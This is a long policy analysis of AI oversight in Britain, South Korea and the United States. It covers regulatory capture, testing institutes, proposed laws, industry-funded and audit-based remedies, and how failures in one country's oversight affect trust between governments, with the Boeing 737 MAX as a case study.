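Britain has a well-funded testing body, UK AISI, but no general AI law, whereas the EU's AI Office has strong legal powers but too few engineers. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the country's science ministry has put off fines for at least a year. The British and South Korean governments also promote the industry they oversee.

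### Britain's missing bill

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government promised to seek legislation on developers of the most powerful AI models. Ministers had in mind a short bill requiring companies to hand over models for testing, which they were doing voluntarily. According to Computer Weekly's opinion piece *The upcoming King's Speech*, a draft was due by the end of 2024, and ministers later announced a consultation. Neither the draft nor the consultation had appeared by March 2026. Andy Burnham has since replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no sign of a government bill under him.

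The Guardian reported two reasons for the delay. In February 2025 its Labour sources said that ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wanted a larger bill that would also cover copyright, which the House of Lords had been fighting the government over. The extra work of writing a larger bill hardly explains why there was still no draft more than a year later.

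The first reason points to political control that happened to suit the companies. No public evidence shows that a developer asked for the delay. But a government worried about losing investment may drop a rule before anyone lobbies against it. The test for capture would miss this influence because it requires deliberate action by companies.

The Labour backbencher Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, and Parliament's human rights committee called for an AI law. Bills without government support rarely pass, so Sobel's is mainly a way to put pressure on ministers.

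### From "safety" to "security"

Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, four months before its American counterpart dropped "safety" from its name. The government said the institute would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The change narrowed what the institute looks for. Other regulators would now have to find out whether Larch's model ranked job applicants unfairly. But the change did little to reduce scrutiny of frontier developers, whose models are the most likely to help with a cyberattack. Other countries' institutes made a similar change. In *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks, South Korea official* (Yoo, 2025), the head of South Korea's institute describes a general shift towards malicious uses of AI. A wish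 to please Washington, or a sincere judgment about which dangers matter most, explains the new name better than industry pressure does.

### Agreements with the companies

On the day of the renaming, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its Claude models in public services. It signed a similar agreement with OpenAI in July 2025, which also covered possible investment in British data centres, and another with Google DeepMind that December. None of the three is legally binding.

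The same government negotiates these agreements and the separate arrangements for testing models. Suppose ministers hope that Larch will build a data centre in Wales, and UK AISI then finds that Larch's new model can break into hospital networks. Officials can still press Larch to fix the model, but they know that the country could lose the data centre if they quarrel in public, and Larch knows they are aware of this. There is no evidence that UK AISI has softened a finding under such pressure, though an institute with its own legal duties would find it easier to resist.

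### Advisers and former politicians

Matt Clifford had ties to both the technology industry and the government. He co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in technology start-ups, and wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the growth strategy that the government adopted in January 2025. He also advised Starmer on AI until later that year. His firm stood to gain from a growing AI industry, but he had also helped to set up the safety institute, and his plan recommended expanding it.

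Several former politicians have gone to work for AI companies:

- Nick Clegg, deputy prime minister until 2015, joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2018 and ran its global affairs until early 2025.
- Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister in 2023, became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025. He said he would give the money to charity.
- George Osborne, chancellor until 2016, agreed in December 2025 to run OpenAI's programme of partnerships with governments.

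Sunak's case is the most awkward because the institute he created tests Anthropic's models. The official watchdog for former ministers' jobs barred him from lobbying the government for two years after he left office, a period that ended in July 2026. Osborne, who had been out of government for nearly a decade, faced no such limit.

These men can reach ministers, but their hiring doesn't explain why there is still no bill. The bill was already overdue in February 2025, months before Sunak or Osborne took their jobs. Any influence they have is more likely to show in what the government does next.

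### What UK AISI's connections can and can't do

UK AISI has made up for some of its lack of legal power through connections in government. One was Jade Leung's second job as the prime minister's AI adviser. It gained another in September 2025, when a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director, according to Transformer. An adviser in Downing Street can show the prime minister a test result the same day. Someone from GCHQ knows which parts of the intelligence and security services need to hear about it, and people there are more likely to trust someone who has worked in intelligence.

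Such links are easy to lose. It is unclear whether Leung remained an adviser when Burnham took over. A reorganisation has since eliminated the science department that had funded the institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

They also affect only people inside the British government. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain was the only country besides the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety* reported that he would consider regulation if the voluntary system stopped working. A month later, news broke that OpenAI and Anthropic would not submit new models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* attributes this to the Trump administration, which had blocked access for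 testers outside the United States.

WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that testing had resumed by 12 October, after talks with developers and the US government. So British diplomacy worked, but for some weeks the best-funded testers discussed here could not examine the newest American models, and British officials had no power to compel access.

A British law would have solved only part of this because, like the EU's law, it would not bind the US government. If Parliament forbade the sale of untested models, Larch might keep its model off the British market. That would protect the country from some dangers, but a criminal abroad could still use the model to attack a British hospital.

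The voluntary system had now failed in the way Narayan had described, yet he did not propose compulsory testing in his speech that October. He told developers not to release systems they couldn't control, but he had no power to stop them. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in the plans. She pointed out that even the incident reporting under consideration might bind only the victims. In that case, a hospital would have to report an attack, but the developer whose model carried it out would not.

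UK AISI's most likely route to legal powers is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords that month. Lord Tarassenko had proposed three amendments on statutory powers for UK AISI. The government was resisting a separate proposal for a single cyber regulator.

Britain has regulators with powers over particular harms. Its data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, can act when an AI company mishandles personal data. After the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the office said it was monitoring developments closely, according to ITPro's *Reports*, which falls short of an investigation.

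### What South Korea's law requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act covers AI in sensitive fields such as health care and hiring, labels on AI-generated content, and the safety of the most powerful models. DigitalToday reports that the safety duties apply only if a model meets three conditions. It must have been trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, use state-of-the-art technology, and threaten people's basic rights broadly and seriously. The developer must then identify, assess and reduce the risks and keep monitoring the system, according to 윤 (2026), in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*.

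When the law took effect, the science ministry believed no model in the world met all three conditions, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The computing threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The third condition may matter more, because a model can exceed any computing threshold and still avoid the safety rules if officials don't consider its dangers serious enough. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* argues that the ministry used the enforcement decree, which fills in the law's details, to keep the law's reach as small as possible. For example, the ministry could have used it to add to the list of sensitive fields but chose not to.

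Some legislators evidently doubt that the law can deal with the newest models. In August 2026, Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and nine colleagues introduced an amendment that would let the state designate and manage models that endanger national security or public safety. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counts it among nine such bills in about six weeks.

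The penalties are small. A company that breaks the rules first gets an order to correct the problem. If it ignores the order, the ministry can fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,300), which is less than six weeks' pay for one of UK AISI's top specialists.

### Executives from LG and Naver

Several people in charge of South Korean AI policy used to work for companies the policy affects. LG and the internet company Naver both develop their own AI models.

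| Person | Former job | Government post |
|---|---|---|
| Bae Kyung-hoon | Head of LG AI Research | Science minister and deputy prime minister |
| Ha Jung-woo | Head of Naver's AI Innovation Center | Standing vice-chair of the presidential AI strategy council |
| Han Seong-sook | Chief executive of Naver, 2017–2021 | Prime minister from 1 July 2026 |
| Lee Hai-min | Engineer at Google | Senior presidential secretary for AI from August 2026 |

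Bae's ministry enforces the Act, so he decides how strictly to police AI products while also launching one. On 1 December, still in office, he told the cabinet that a free state chatbot would be almost 90% as good as some foreign companies' paid services (CNA's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says*).

Ha has changed jobs more often. President Lee Jae-myung made him the first senior presidential secretary for AI in June 2025 (The Korea Times' *Korea names inaugural senior secretary for AI* (2025)). He resigned the following April to run for parliament in Busan, lost by 1.7 percentage points and returned in August as vice-chair of the council (세계일보's *AI수석→국회의원 후보→낙선…다시 AI로 돌아온 하정우*). Opposition politicians complained of a revolving door between politics and government jobs but hardly mentioned Naver. A spokesman for the People Power Party said that the council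 was not a waiting room for defeated candidates.

The moves also reduced the government's capacity somewhat. Ha's old post and the council's vice-chairmanship, whose previous holder had also left to run for parliament, were vacant for about four months, according to MLex's *South Korean president fills two vacant AI policy posts, creates third* (2026).

By November Ha was chairing the council as it adopted common principles for future AI legislation (세계일보's *정부, AI 입법 기준 통일…초지능·사이버보안 등 7개 TF 가동*). Legislators had introduced 477 AI bills since the current parliament opened in 2024. Under the principles, ministries should consider amending the Basic Act or another existing law before they propose a new one. This could prevent much duplication. It also gives Ha, a former Naver executive, a say in nearly every AI law the government drafts.

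Bae's and Ha's industry ties cannot explain the low cap on fines, because the National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024, before Lee became president and before either man entered government. The decree and the grace period came later, when both were in office. But Lee had picked them because he wanted South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and he would probably have found other enthusiasts if they had refused. Han also promised to ease regulation on the day she became prime minister, according to The Korea Herald's *Han becomes South Korea's 1st female PM since 2007*. An elected president appears to have chosen a government that shares his outlook, and there is no public evidence that Bae, Ha or Han favoured a former employer.

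### Who wanted the grace period

In September 2025 the ministry rejected calls to suspend the regulatory parts of the Act but offered companies a grace period on fines (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions*). It planned to set the length in consultation with "stakeholders" (Chambers and Partners, *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act*). The grace period lasts at least a year, and the government may extend it. The Act's duties already apply, but the ministry will generally not investigate or fine anyone unless there is serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations, according to the US International Trade Administration.

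The request is hard to trace to particular companies. DigitalToday presents the grace period as the government's answer to fears that the law would hold back the domestic industry. Start-ups shared those fears. Lim Jung-wook of the Startup Alliance described their resentment as "why do we have to be the first to do this?" in The News International's *South Korea passes world’s first comprehensive AI law, reshaping global regulation*, but he was speaking in January 2026, after the ministry had made its decision.

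In October the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents bigger companies, sent the ministry 19 requests, some of them about powerful models (조, in *한경협 "사내 업무용 AI 규제 명확히 해야"…19개 개선 건의*). At least one seems fair. The federation wants a firm to bear the duties if it turns an ordinary office tool into a system that affects people's safety, and EU law has a similar rule. That month a policy chief at Amazon Web Services praised South Korea for putting guidance before enforcement (심, in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*).

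The ministry also had a practical reason to delay, because it was still working out what the law meant. 서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다* (2026) reported in September that officials were revising the guidelines on AI in sensitive fields, aiming for January 2027 and promising them by the middle of that year at the latest. It would be unfair to fine a company under guidelines that the ministry itself considers too vague. But unfinished guidelines don't justify suspending investigations, which might have shown officials what the guidelines needed to cover.

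No fine or investigation under the Act appears to have become public by early December 2026. Companies judge for themselves whether their systems fall into a sensitive field and can ask the ministry if they are unsure. The ministry had received only about ten requests by September. Either most companies found the question easy to answer, or they saw little reason to ask while nobody was checking.

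### The Korean AI Safety Institute

South Korea also has testers, though it started with far fewer than Britain. Its AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a state electronics research institute, with eight seconded staff and plans for about 30 (The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation*). No headcount for 2026 is public, but its director, Kim Myung-joo, expected funding to rise sharply that year.

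Kim said at the opening that the institute was not a regulator and would make sure safety rules didn't hinder Korean companies abroad. Two months later, he said it would not publish its evaluation results, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director*. If the institute keeps its results private, it has to rely on the ministry to act on them, and the ministry has suspended most enforcement.

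### Which arrangement protects more?

If Larch released its hospital-hacking model in both countries, British testers with early access would have a fair chance of finding the danger and telling Larch, which could then fix the model or ignore the warning. In South Korea, the safety duties might not apply at all. If they did, Larch would have to assess the danger itself, and if it skipped the assessment, officials would probably not investigate until something terrible had happened.

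Judging by the record so far, Britain's arrangement has protected people more. Developers' own documents list weaknesses that UK AISI found, while South Korea's rules for powerful models have had no visible effect on any model. But a company or a foreign government can end the British protection within a month. The Korean law stays in force even if Larch objects, and the ministry could start enforcing it without needing anything from parliament.

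That comparison can't show that capacity matters more than legal powers in general. South Korea hasn't really tried powers without capacity, since it has suspended the powers too. Its law is also less than a year old, while UK AISI has been testing models since 2023 and benefits from Britain's long intelligence partnership with the United States, an advantage South Korea couldn't gain through more funding. The benefits of testing are also easier to see than those of the law. Testers can publish what they find, but there would be no public record of a Korean company quietly fixing a product because of the new law.

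Researchers would learn more from changes within each country than from comparing the two. If South Korea begins investigations in 2027, researchers could check whether companies ask the ministry more questions and document more risks than they did in 2026. If Parliament gives UK AISI the right to demand a model, researchers could check whether the institute gets models earlier and whether companies fix more of the problems it finds.

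## Safeguards against capture and weak capacity

British AI testers lack legal powers, and South Korean officials barely use theirs. Governments have faced both problems in medicines, finance, pollution control and workplace safety, and their experience gives some idea of what would help with AI. Each remedy addresses only some of the causes of weak rules.

### Conflict-of-interest rules

Conflict-of-interest rules help prevent officials from being swayed by a financial stake in a company or the hope of a later job there. They do little about companies' private access to officials or an outlook that officials share with the industry.

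Divestment removes a stake completely, but it deters people with a lot to sell. American law reduces the cost by letting officials postpone capital gains tax when they must sell, if they reinvest in government bonds or diversified funds. Special government employees, such as David Sacks when he was AI czar, can't use this relief. Extending it to them would weaken the argument that investors will serve only if they keep their investments, though it wouldn't make shares in a young private company easier to sell.

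Recusal is less burdensome but suits only narrow conflicts. If Collin Burns had kept his job at CAISI and stayed out of decisions about Anthropic, he could still have supervised tests of models from the other four large American developers. An adviser with as many AI investments as Sacks had would have to recuse himself from most of his job.

An ethics waiver leaves the conflict of interest in place, so its value to the public depends on what it discloses. A useful waiver would give the rough value of each stake, list the decisions it covers, and be published before the official makes any of them. Even then, disclosure can backfire. For *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had advisers help other people guess the value of jars of coins. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were high exaggerated more if the guessers knew about this incentive, and the guessers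 didn't discount the advice enough.

Cooling-off periods have a modest record. Kalmenovitz and colleagues expected very little extra effect from doubling the American one-year restriction. The restriction also fits badly with attempts to pay experts more. A House bill on CAISI would let the commerce secretary pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice president earns. That is well above the pay at which the restriction starts, so the best-paid testers would face a limit on their next job that lower-paid colleagues would not.

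According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*, a Senate bill would expand agencies' power to hire AI experts but also require audits of temporary fellows, the group Senator Ted Cruz had complained about.

### A legal footing for CAISI

Congress has never passed a law establishing CAISI, so an administration that dislikes it could close it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to make it permanent. At a hearing described in MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, he called it unhealthy for every administration to "spin up a brand-new agency." In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved his bill, H.R. 9363, by 29 votes to 0.

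The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) contains the main terms:

- Congress could give the centre $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032.
- The White House would have to include the director in any process between agencies on AI policy.
- The director could publish evaluations but wouldn't have to.
- The centre would have no power to regulate.
- The law would expire after five years.

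The first of these terms only permits spending, and Congress decides each year how much an agency gets. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure than $20 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte told the July hearing covered by FedScoop that the real need was closer to $100 million. He and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had proposed that sum in a broader draft, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

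Obernolte offered an amendment to put the $100 million into H.R. 9363 but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know what CAISI would need. Transformer instead attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that caps such bills at a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year and a quarter of the budget is spent on computing, $20 million would pay for 50 specialists and $100 million for 250. But only 15 of them could receive the special pay, because Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have let the centre hire as many technical experts as it needed.

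Had the bill been law in 2026, CAISI's director would have had a right to take part if the White House had convened agencies over Anthropic's Fable model. This is probably the bill's most useful provision, because the centre's tests had so little influence. But the commerce secretary would still have appointed the director, and the bill would not have protected Burns from dismissal after four days. Officials could also still have stopped the public reports by pressuring the director, who would have been free not to publish. The bill also doesn't forbid the arrangement reported in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), under which staff informally answer to a White House office.

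Even a much stronger law can't make hostile leaders run an agency well. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by statute in 2010 and let it draw money from the Federal Reserve rather than depend on annual budgets. In February 2025 its acting director still ordered staff to stop nearly all their work. The statute gave the staff union grounds to sue to keep the bureau open, which CAISI's staff would lack today, but keeping an agency open doesn't protect anyone if its staff are idle.

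H.R. 9363 also makes a large concession to companies. Nothing a developer gives the centre could become public without the developer's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the related activity. Larch might then be more willing to hand over its internal records, but regulators couldn't act on them unless they learned the same facts from another source. It is unclear whether the ban would also cover what testers discover by running the model themselves.

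On another point, the committee moved the bill away from industry. It dropped a requirement in the original version, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), that the director consult AI developers before publishing any standard. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade body, still endorsed the bill. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had endorsed a 2024 forerunner, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act*. Companies give up little by supporting such bills, or by asking for better-funded testers, as long as the testers can't regulate them.

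Some lawmakers want to move CAISI out of its parent institute, NIST, or even out of the Commerce Department. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which may conflict with warning people about a profitable model. Transformer lists the departments of Energy, War and State as possible homes. Energy has supercomputers and experience with national security science, but War would probably bring more secrecy. Any move would also disrupt a small staff for months. The bill only allows the commerce secretary to study a change within the department, and the secretary has little reason to recommend losing control.

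*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped for a combined vote in December. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse.

### Making the industry pay

AI companies could provide $100 million if Congress won't. American drug makers have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992. A company now pays more than $4 million to apply to sell a new medicine, whether or not the agency approves it, and such fees cover well over half of the FDA's spending on human drugs. In return, the agency commits to deadlines, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years.

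The FDA used the fees to hire hundreds of reviewers, which cut the typical review from about two years to about one within a decade. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper estimate of the harm from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe was 56,000 years of life lost.

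The deadlines may also have made some reviews worse. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to need a severe warning later or to leave the market for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed some of the data. Both studies can be right, because a faster system can save lives overall and still rush decisions made just before a deadline.

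There is less evidence on independence. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm although almost none of its outside advisers supported it, and a congressional inquiry later criticised the agency for working unusually closely with the manufacturer. But patients' groups had also pressed for approval, and the company owed the same fee whether or not the drug was approved. The negotiation held every five years is a clearer problem, because it lets companies help decide how long their regulator may take to review a drug.

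A fee of $5 million per model would be small compared with the cost of a billion-dollar training run, and would raise $100 million a year from 20 American models. It would have to be compulsory, because companies could avoid a fee for voluntary testing by declining to be tested. Congress could also set the amount by formula, without committing the agency to deadlines in return. The EU already charges very large online platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide profits for supervision, without promising them faster work in return.

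Brokers fund and belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that was the model for the Hassabis plan that Trump declined to adopt. FINRA writes rules for brokers, inspects them, and fines or expels offenders. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public must join. To limit capture, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties, and outsiders outnumber industry members on FINRA's board.

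FINRA's record is mixed. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, found that 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and that 44% of those who lost a job over it had another in the industry within a year. There is no similar group of American brokers outside FINRA, so nobody can say whether a government regulator would have done better. FINRA's predecessor ignored warnings from at least five sources about Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud, but the SEC had also missed chances to stop him.

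The comparison fails because an AI body would have far fewer members. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one without endangering its budget. An AI body funded equally by six members would lose a sixth of its income if it expelled one. Six companies can also agree quite easily on what they don't want examined.

### Licensed private auditors

Governments can also license private firms to check developers, which would ease the shortage of public staff. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require two checks. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and taken in more than $50 million, would hire an auditor every year to determine whether it follows its own safety framework. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also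 hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether its framework is good enough.

Having a verifier judge the framework itself would close a gap in existing state laws. A verifier could reject Larch's framework if its condition for adding safeguards were too lax, whereas a compliance auditor would have to accept it.

Dean Ball makes the general case for private oversight in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his plan, government would authorise several competing private bodies, and developers that chose to join one would get protection from lawsuits over their users' misconduct. He argues that lawyers, doctors and media companies, as well as AI developers, could lobby a single regulator for rules that protect their own interests. He also expects Congress to underfund any such regulator. His example is the Bureau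 of Industry and Security, which has too little money and outdated computers even though the export controls it enforces on AI chips are popular.

Ball's prediction about money fits CAISI's experience well, and he concedes that the American and British institutes had managed to hire good staff. He was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model and says it takes no corporate donations. His case is weaker where it relies on competition, because auditors may compete for a developer's business by being lenient.

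Credit-rating agencies show how this happens. They grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and investors used to pay for the grades. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that in the early 1970s, when Moody's already charged borrowers but Standard & Poor's still charged investors, Standard & Poor's gave the same bonds lower ratings. After Standard & Poor's began charging borrowers in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained business, ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's became more generous and predicted defaults less well.

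The FRONTIER Act provides some protection by barring a developer and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and by barring payment that depends on the audit's result. Larch could still replace an auditor who criticised it, and that threat may be enough to influence the auditor. Verifiers face a stronger rule, under which they would lose their licence if models they had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless they had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

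A better arrangement would take the choice of auditor away from the company. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not, and the factories cut their pollution. This is unusually strong evidence, although a factory's pollution is easier to recheck than the danger of an AI model.

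Private auditors would still need a capable government office to license them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill gives this job to a new under secretary of commerce but provides no budget or special hiring powers. The under secretary would have 180 days to write most of the rules, and the bill never mentions CAISI. A poorly staffed office would struggle to tell demanding auditors from lenient ones.

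There may also be few firms to license. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentator's newsletter, warns that a shortage of verifiers could hold up new developers as effectively as a ban, though it notes that the bill orders a yearly review of the auditing market. The newsletter also cites reports that OpenAI's lobbyists back parts of the bill, while Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review instead. Audits depend on records, and *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight starts too late unless companies keep them as events happen.

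According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is rewriting the bill, possibly without Obernolte, so that it would override only weaker state laws and require audits where AI systems help build their successors.

### Publication, public participation and whistleblowers

A duty to publish makes it harder for politicians to bury a finding, and it can make a small agency more effective. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Matthew Johnson (2020) studied American workplace safety inspectors, who in 2009 began issuing press releases about serious violations. Other workplaces nearby then improved. The agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. CAISI has so few developers to deter that it couldn't expect quite the same result, but H.R. 9363 could at least require it to publish its findings within a set time or give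 Congress a written reason for the delay.

Meeting registers disclose private access to officials but do not prevent it. They would have missed the most important contacts of 2026, because Sacks and Amazon's chief executive both phoned officials. A useful register would also record calls and what the company wanted. There is little evidence that registers change decisions, though journalists and researchers would know much less without them.

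Funding can bring in people who couldn't otherwise take part. California makes utilities reimburse consumer groups that contribute substantially to a decision on electricity or gas prices and would struggle to cover the cost themselves. A similar fund could pay for someone to draft amendments for the hospitals that Larch's model endangers. But officials would have to decide who deserves the money, and nobody seems to have shown how much such funding changes the final rules.

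Whistleblowers can supply what companies withhold, such as an internal test that went badly. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in American health care, where the law often gives them a share of the money recovered, and 14% in other industries. Protection from dismissal may therefore achieve less without a reward. California's SB 53 protects AI workers from dismissal but offers no reward. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* also contained a section against retaliation.

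### Where the remedies conflict

Strict conflict-of-interest rules can leave an agency short of experts. Suppose 60 people who could run a serious hacking test apply to CAISI, and 40 of them have worked for a frontier developer in the past two years. A ban on recent employees would leave 20. If CAISI instead hired from all 60 and recused each person from work on a former employer's models, it would lose far less expertise, but it would need enough staff to cover for them, which is easier for a well-funded agency.

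When access is voluntary, a developer that dislikes a published report can withhold its next model. H.R. 9363 addresses this by promising companies confidentiality, but that weakens enforcement. Compulsory access would remove much of the problem. If Larch had to submit its model, CAISI could publish more freely, and Congress would have less reason to keep Larch's records from regulators.

| Remedy | Mechanism it blocks | Strength of evidence | Main drawback |
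|---|---|---|---|
| Divestment | Financial stake | Weak, though the logic is simple | Deters wealthy experts |
| Recusal | Stake in, or past job at, one company | Weak | Useless for broad conflicts |
| Published waivers | Hidden stakes | Mixed; disclosure can increase bias | Leaves the conflict in place |
| Cooling-off periods | Hope of a later job | Moderate; small effect | Discourages recruits |
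| Law establishing CAISI | Closure; exclusion from decisions | Weak | Hostile leaders can still idle it |
| Compulsory fees | Lack of money and staff | Strong on speed, disputed on safety | Companies may bargain for deadlines |
| Industry self-regulator | Lack of money and staff | Mixed | Few members, each with great leverage |
| Auditors that companies choose | Lack of public staff | Strong evidence of leniency | Companies can replace a strict auditor |
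| Auditors that government assigns | Lack of staff; auditors' dependence on clients | Strong, but from pollution control | Needs a capable licensing office |
| Duty to publish | Suppressed findings | Strong in workplace safety | May cost voluntary access |
| Meeting registers | Hidden private access | Weak | Easy to avoid by telephone |
| Funded public participation | One-sided information | Weak | Officials choose whom to fund |
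| Whistleblower rewards | Withheld information | Moderate | Needs staff who can check claims |

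## Effects on trust between governments

Only a few governments can test a frontier model in depth. The others have to rely on someone else's tests or do without, and even a capable government saves time by accepting a partner's results. Industry capture or weak capacity in one country can therefore leave people in another less safe.

### What a government needs before it relies on foreign tests

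Suppose a Norwegian ministry with no testers of its own is deciding whether hospitals may use Larch's new model. CAISI reports that the model can't break into a hospital network. Before the ministry acts on that finding, it needs to know about four things:

- **Competence:** would CAISI's testers have found the danger if it existed?
- **Independence from the developer:** would they have reported it over Larch's objections?
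- **Disclosure:** can Norway see the methods, and would it hear about a bad result as readily as a good one?
- **Continuity:** will CAISI test the next version in a comparable way, and will Norway still get the results?

A failure in one of these can undermine the others. If officials in Washington sometimes suppress bad results, the Norwegian government can't tell whether a model with no published results failed its tests or was never tested, however good the testers are.

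| Mechanism | Condition it damages most | What could go wrong for Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Financial stakes and hope of a later job | Independence | An official reads a borderline result in Larch's favour |
| Lobbying and campaign money | Independence | Larch passes a standard that it helped to weaken |
| Voluntary access to models | Disclosure | Testers soften a report so that Larch will submit its next model |
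| Company control of information | Competence | Testers never see Larch's records of earlier break-ins |
| Too little money and staff | Competence | Testers miss a danger, and Norway takes their silence for safety |
| Turnover of leaders | Continuity | A new director drops the test on which Norway relied |
| Political control | Disclosure | The White House withholds a finding |

Foreign governments can see only some of these problems. Norway, for example, could learn from the news that another country's oversight agency has no director, but it couldn't tell from reading a finding whether the agency had softened it because of industry ties. Foreign governments will therefore probably react more to visible instability than to conflicts of interest, even where the conflicts do more harm.

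### The Boeing 737 MAX

Civil aviation regulators have relied on each other in this way for decades. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an American aircraft, other countries' regulators usually approve it after limited checks of their own. The FAA in turn lets Boeing employees do much of the certification work, because it cannot hire enough engineers to do it all itself. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX.

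The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high, and it relied on only one sensor at a time. During development Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, and many FAA engineers didn't learn of the change. In a later settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about how MCAS worked.

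In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and all 189 people on board died. That December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The estimate became public only a year later. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people.

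China grounded the MAX the next day, and Britain and the EU followed a day later. The FAA still said it had no basis for a grounding, and Boeing's chief executive phoned President Trump to vouch for the aircraft. The United States grounded it on 13 March, after dozens of other countries.

Regulators' later actions are better evidence of distrust than the early groundings. Some regulators may just have been more cautious, and China was fighting a trade war with the United States while developing a rival airliner. Patrick Ky, who ran the EU's aviation safety agency, later told the European Parliament that his agency would approve Boeing's design changes itself and delegate nothing to the FAA. It then flew its own tests. The FAA cleared the MAX in November 2020. Canada and the EU waited until January 2021 and set some conditions of their own, and China's regulator didn't approve the changes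 until that December.

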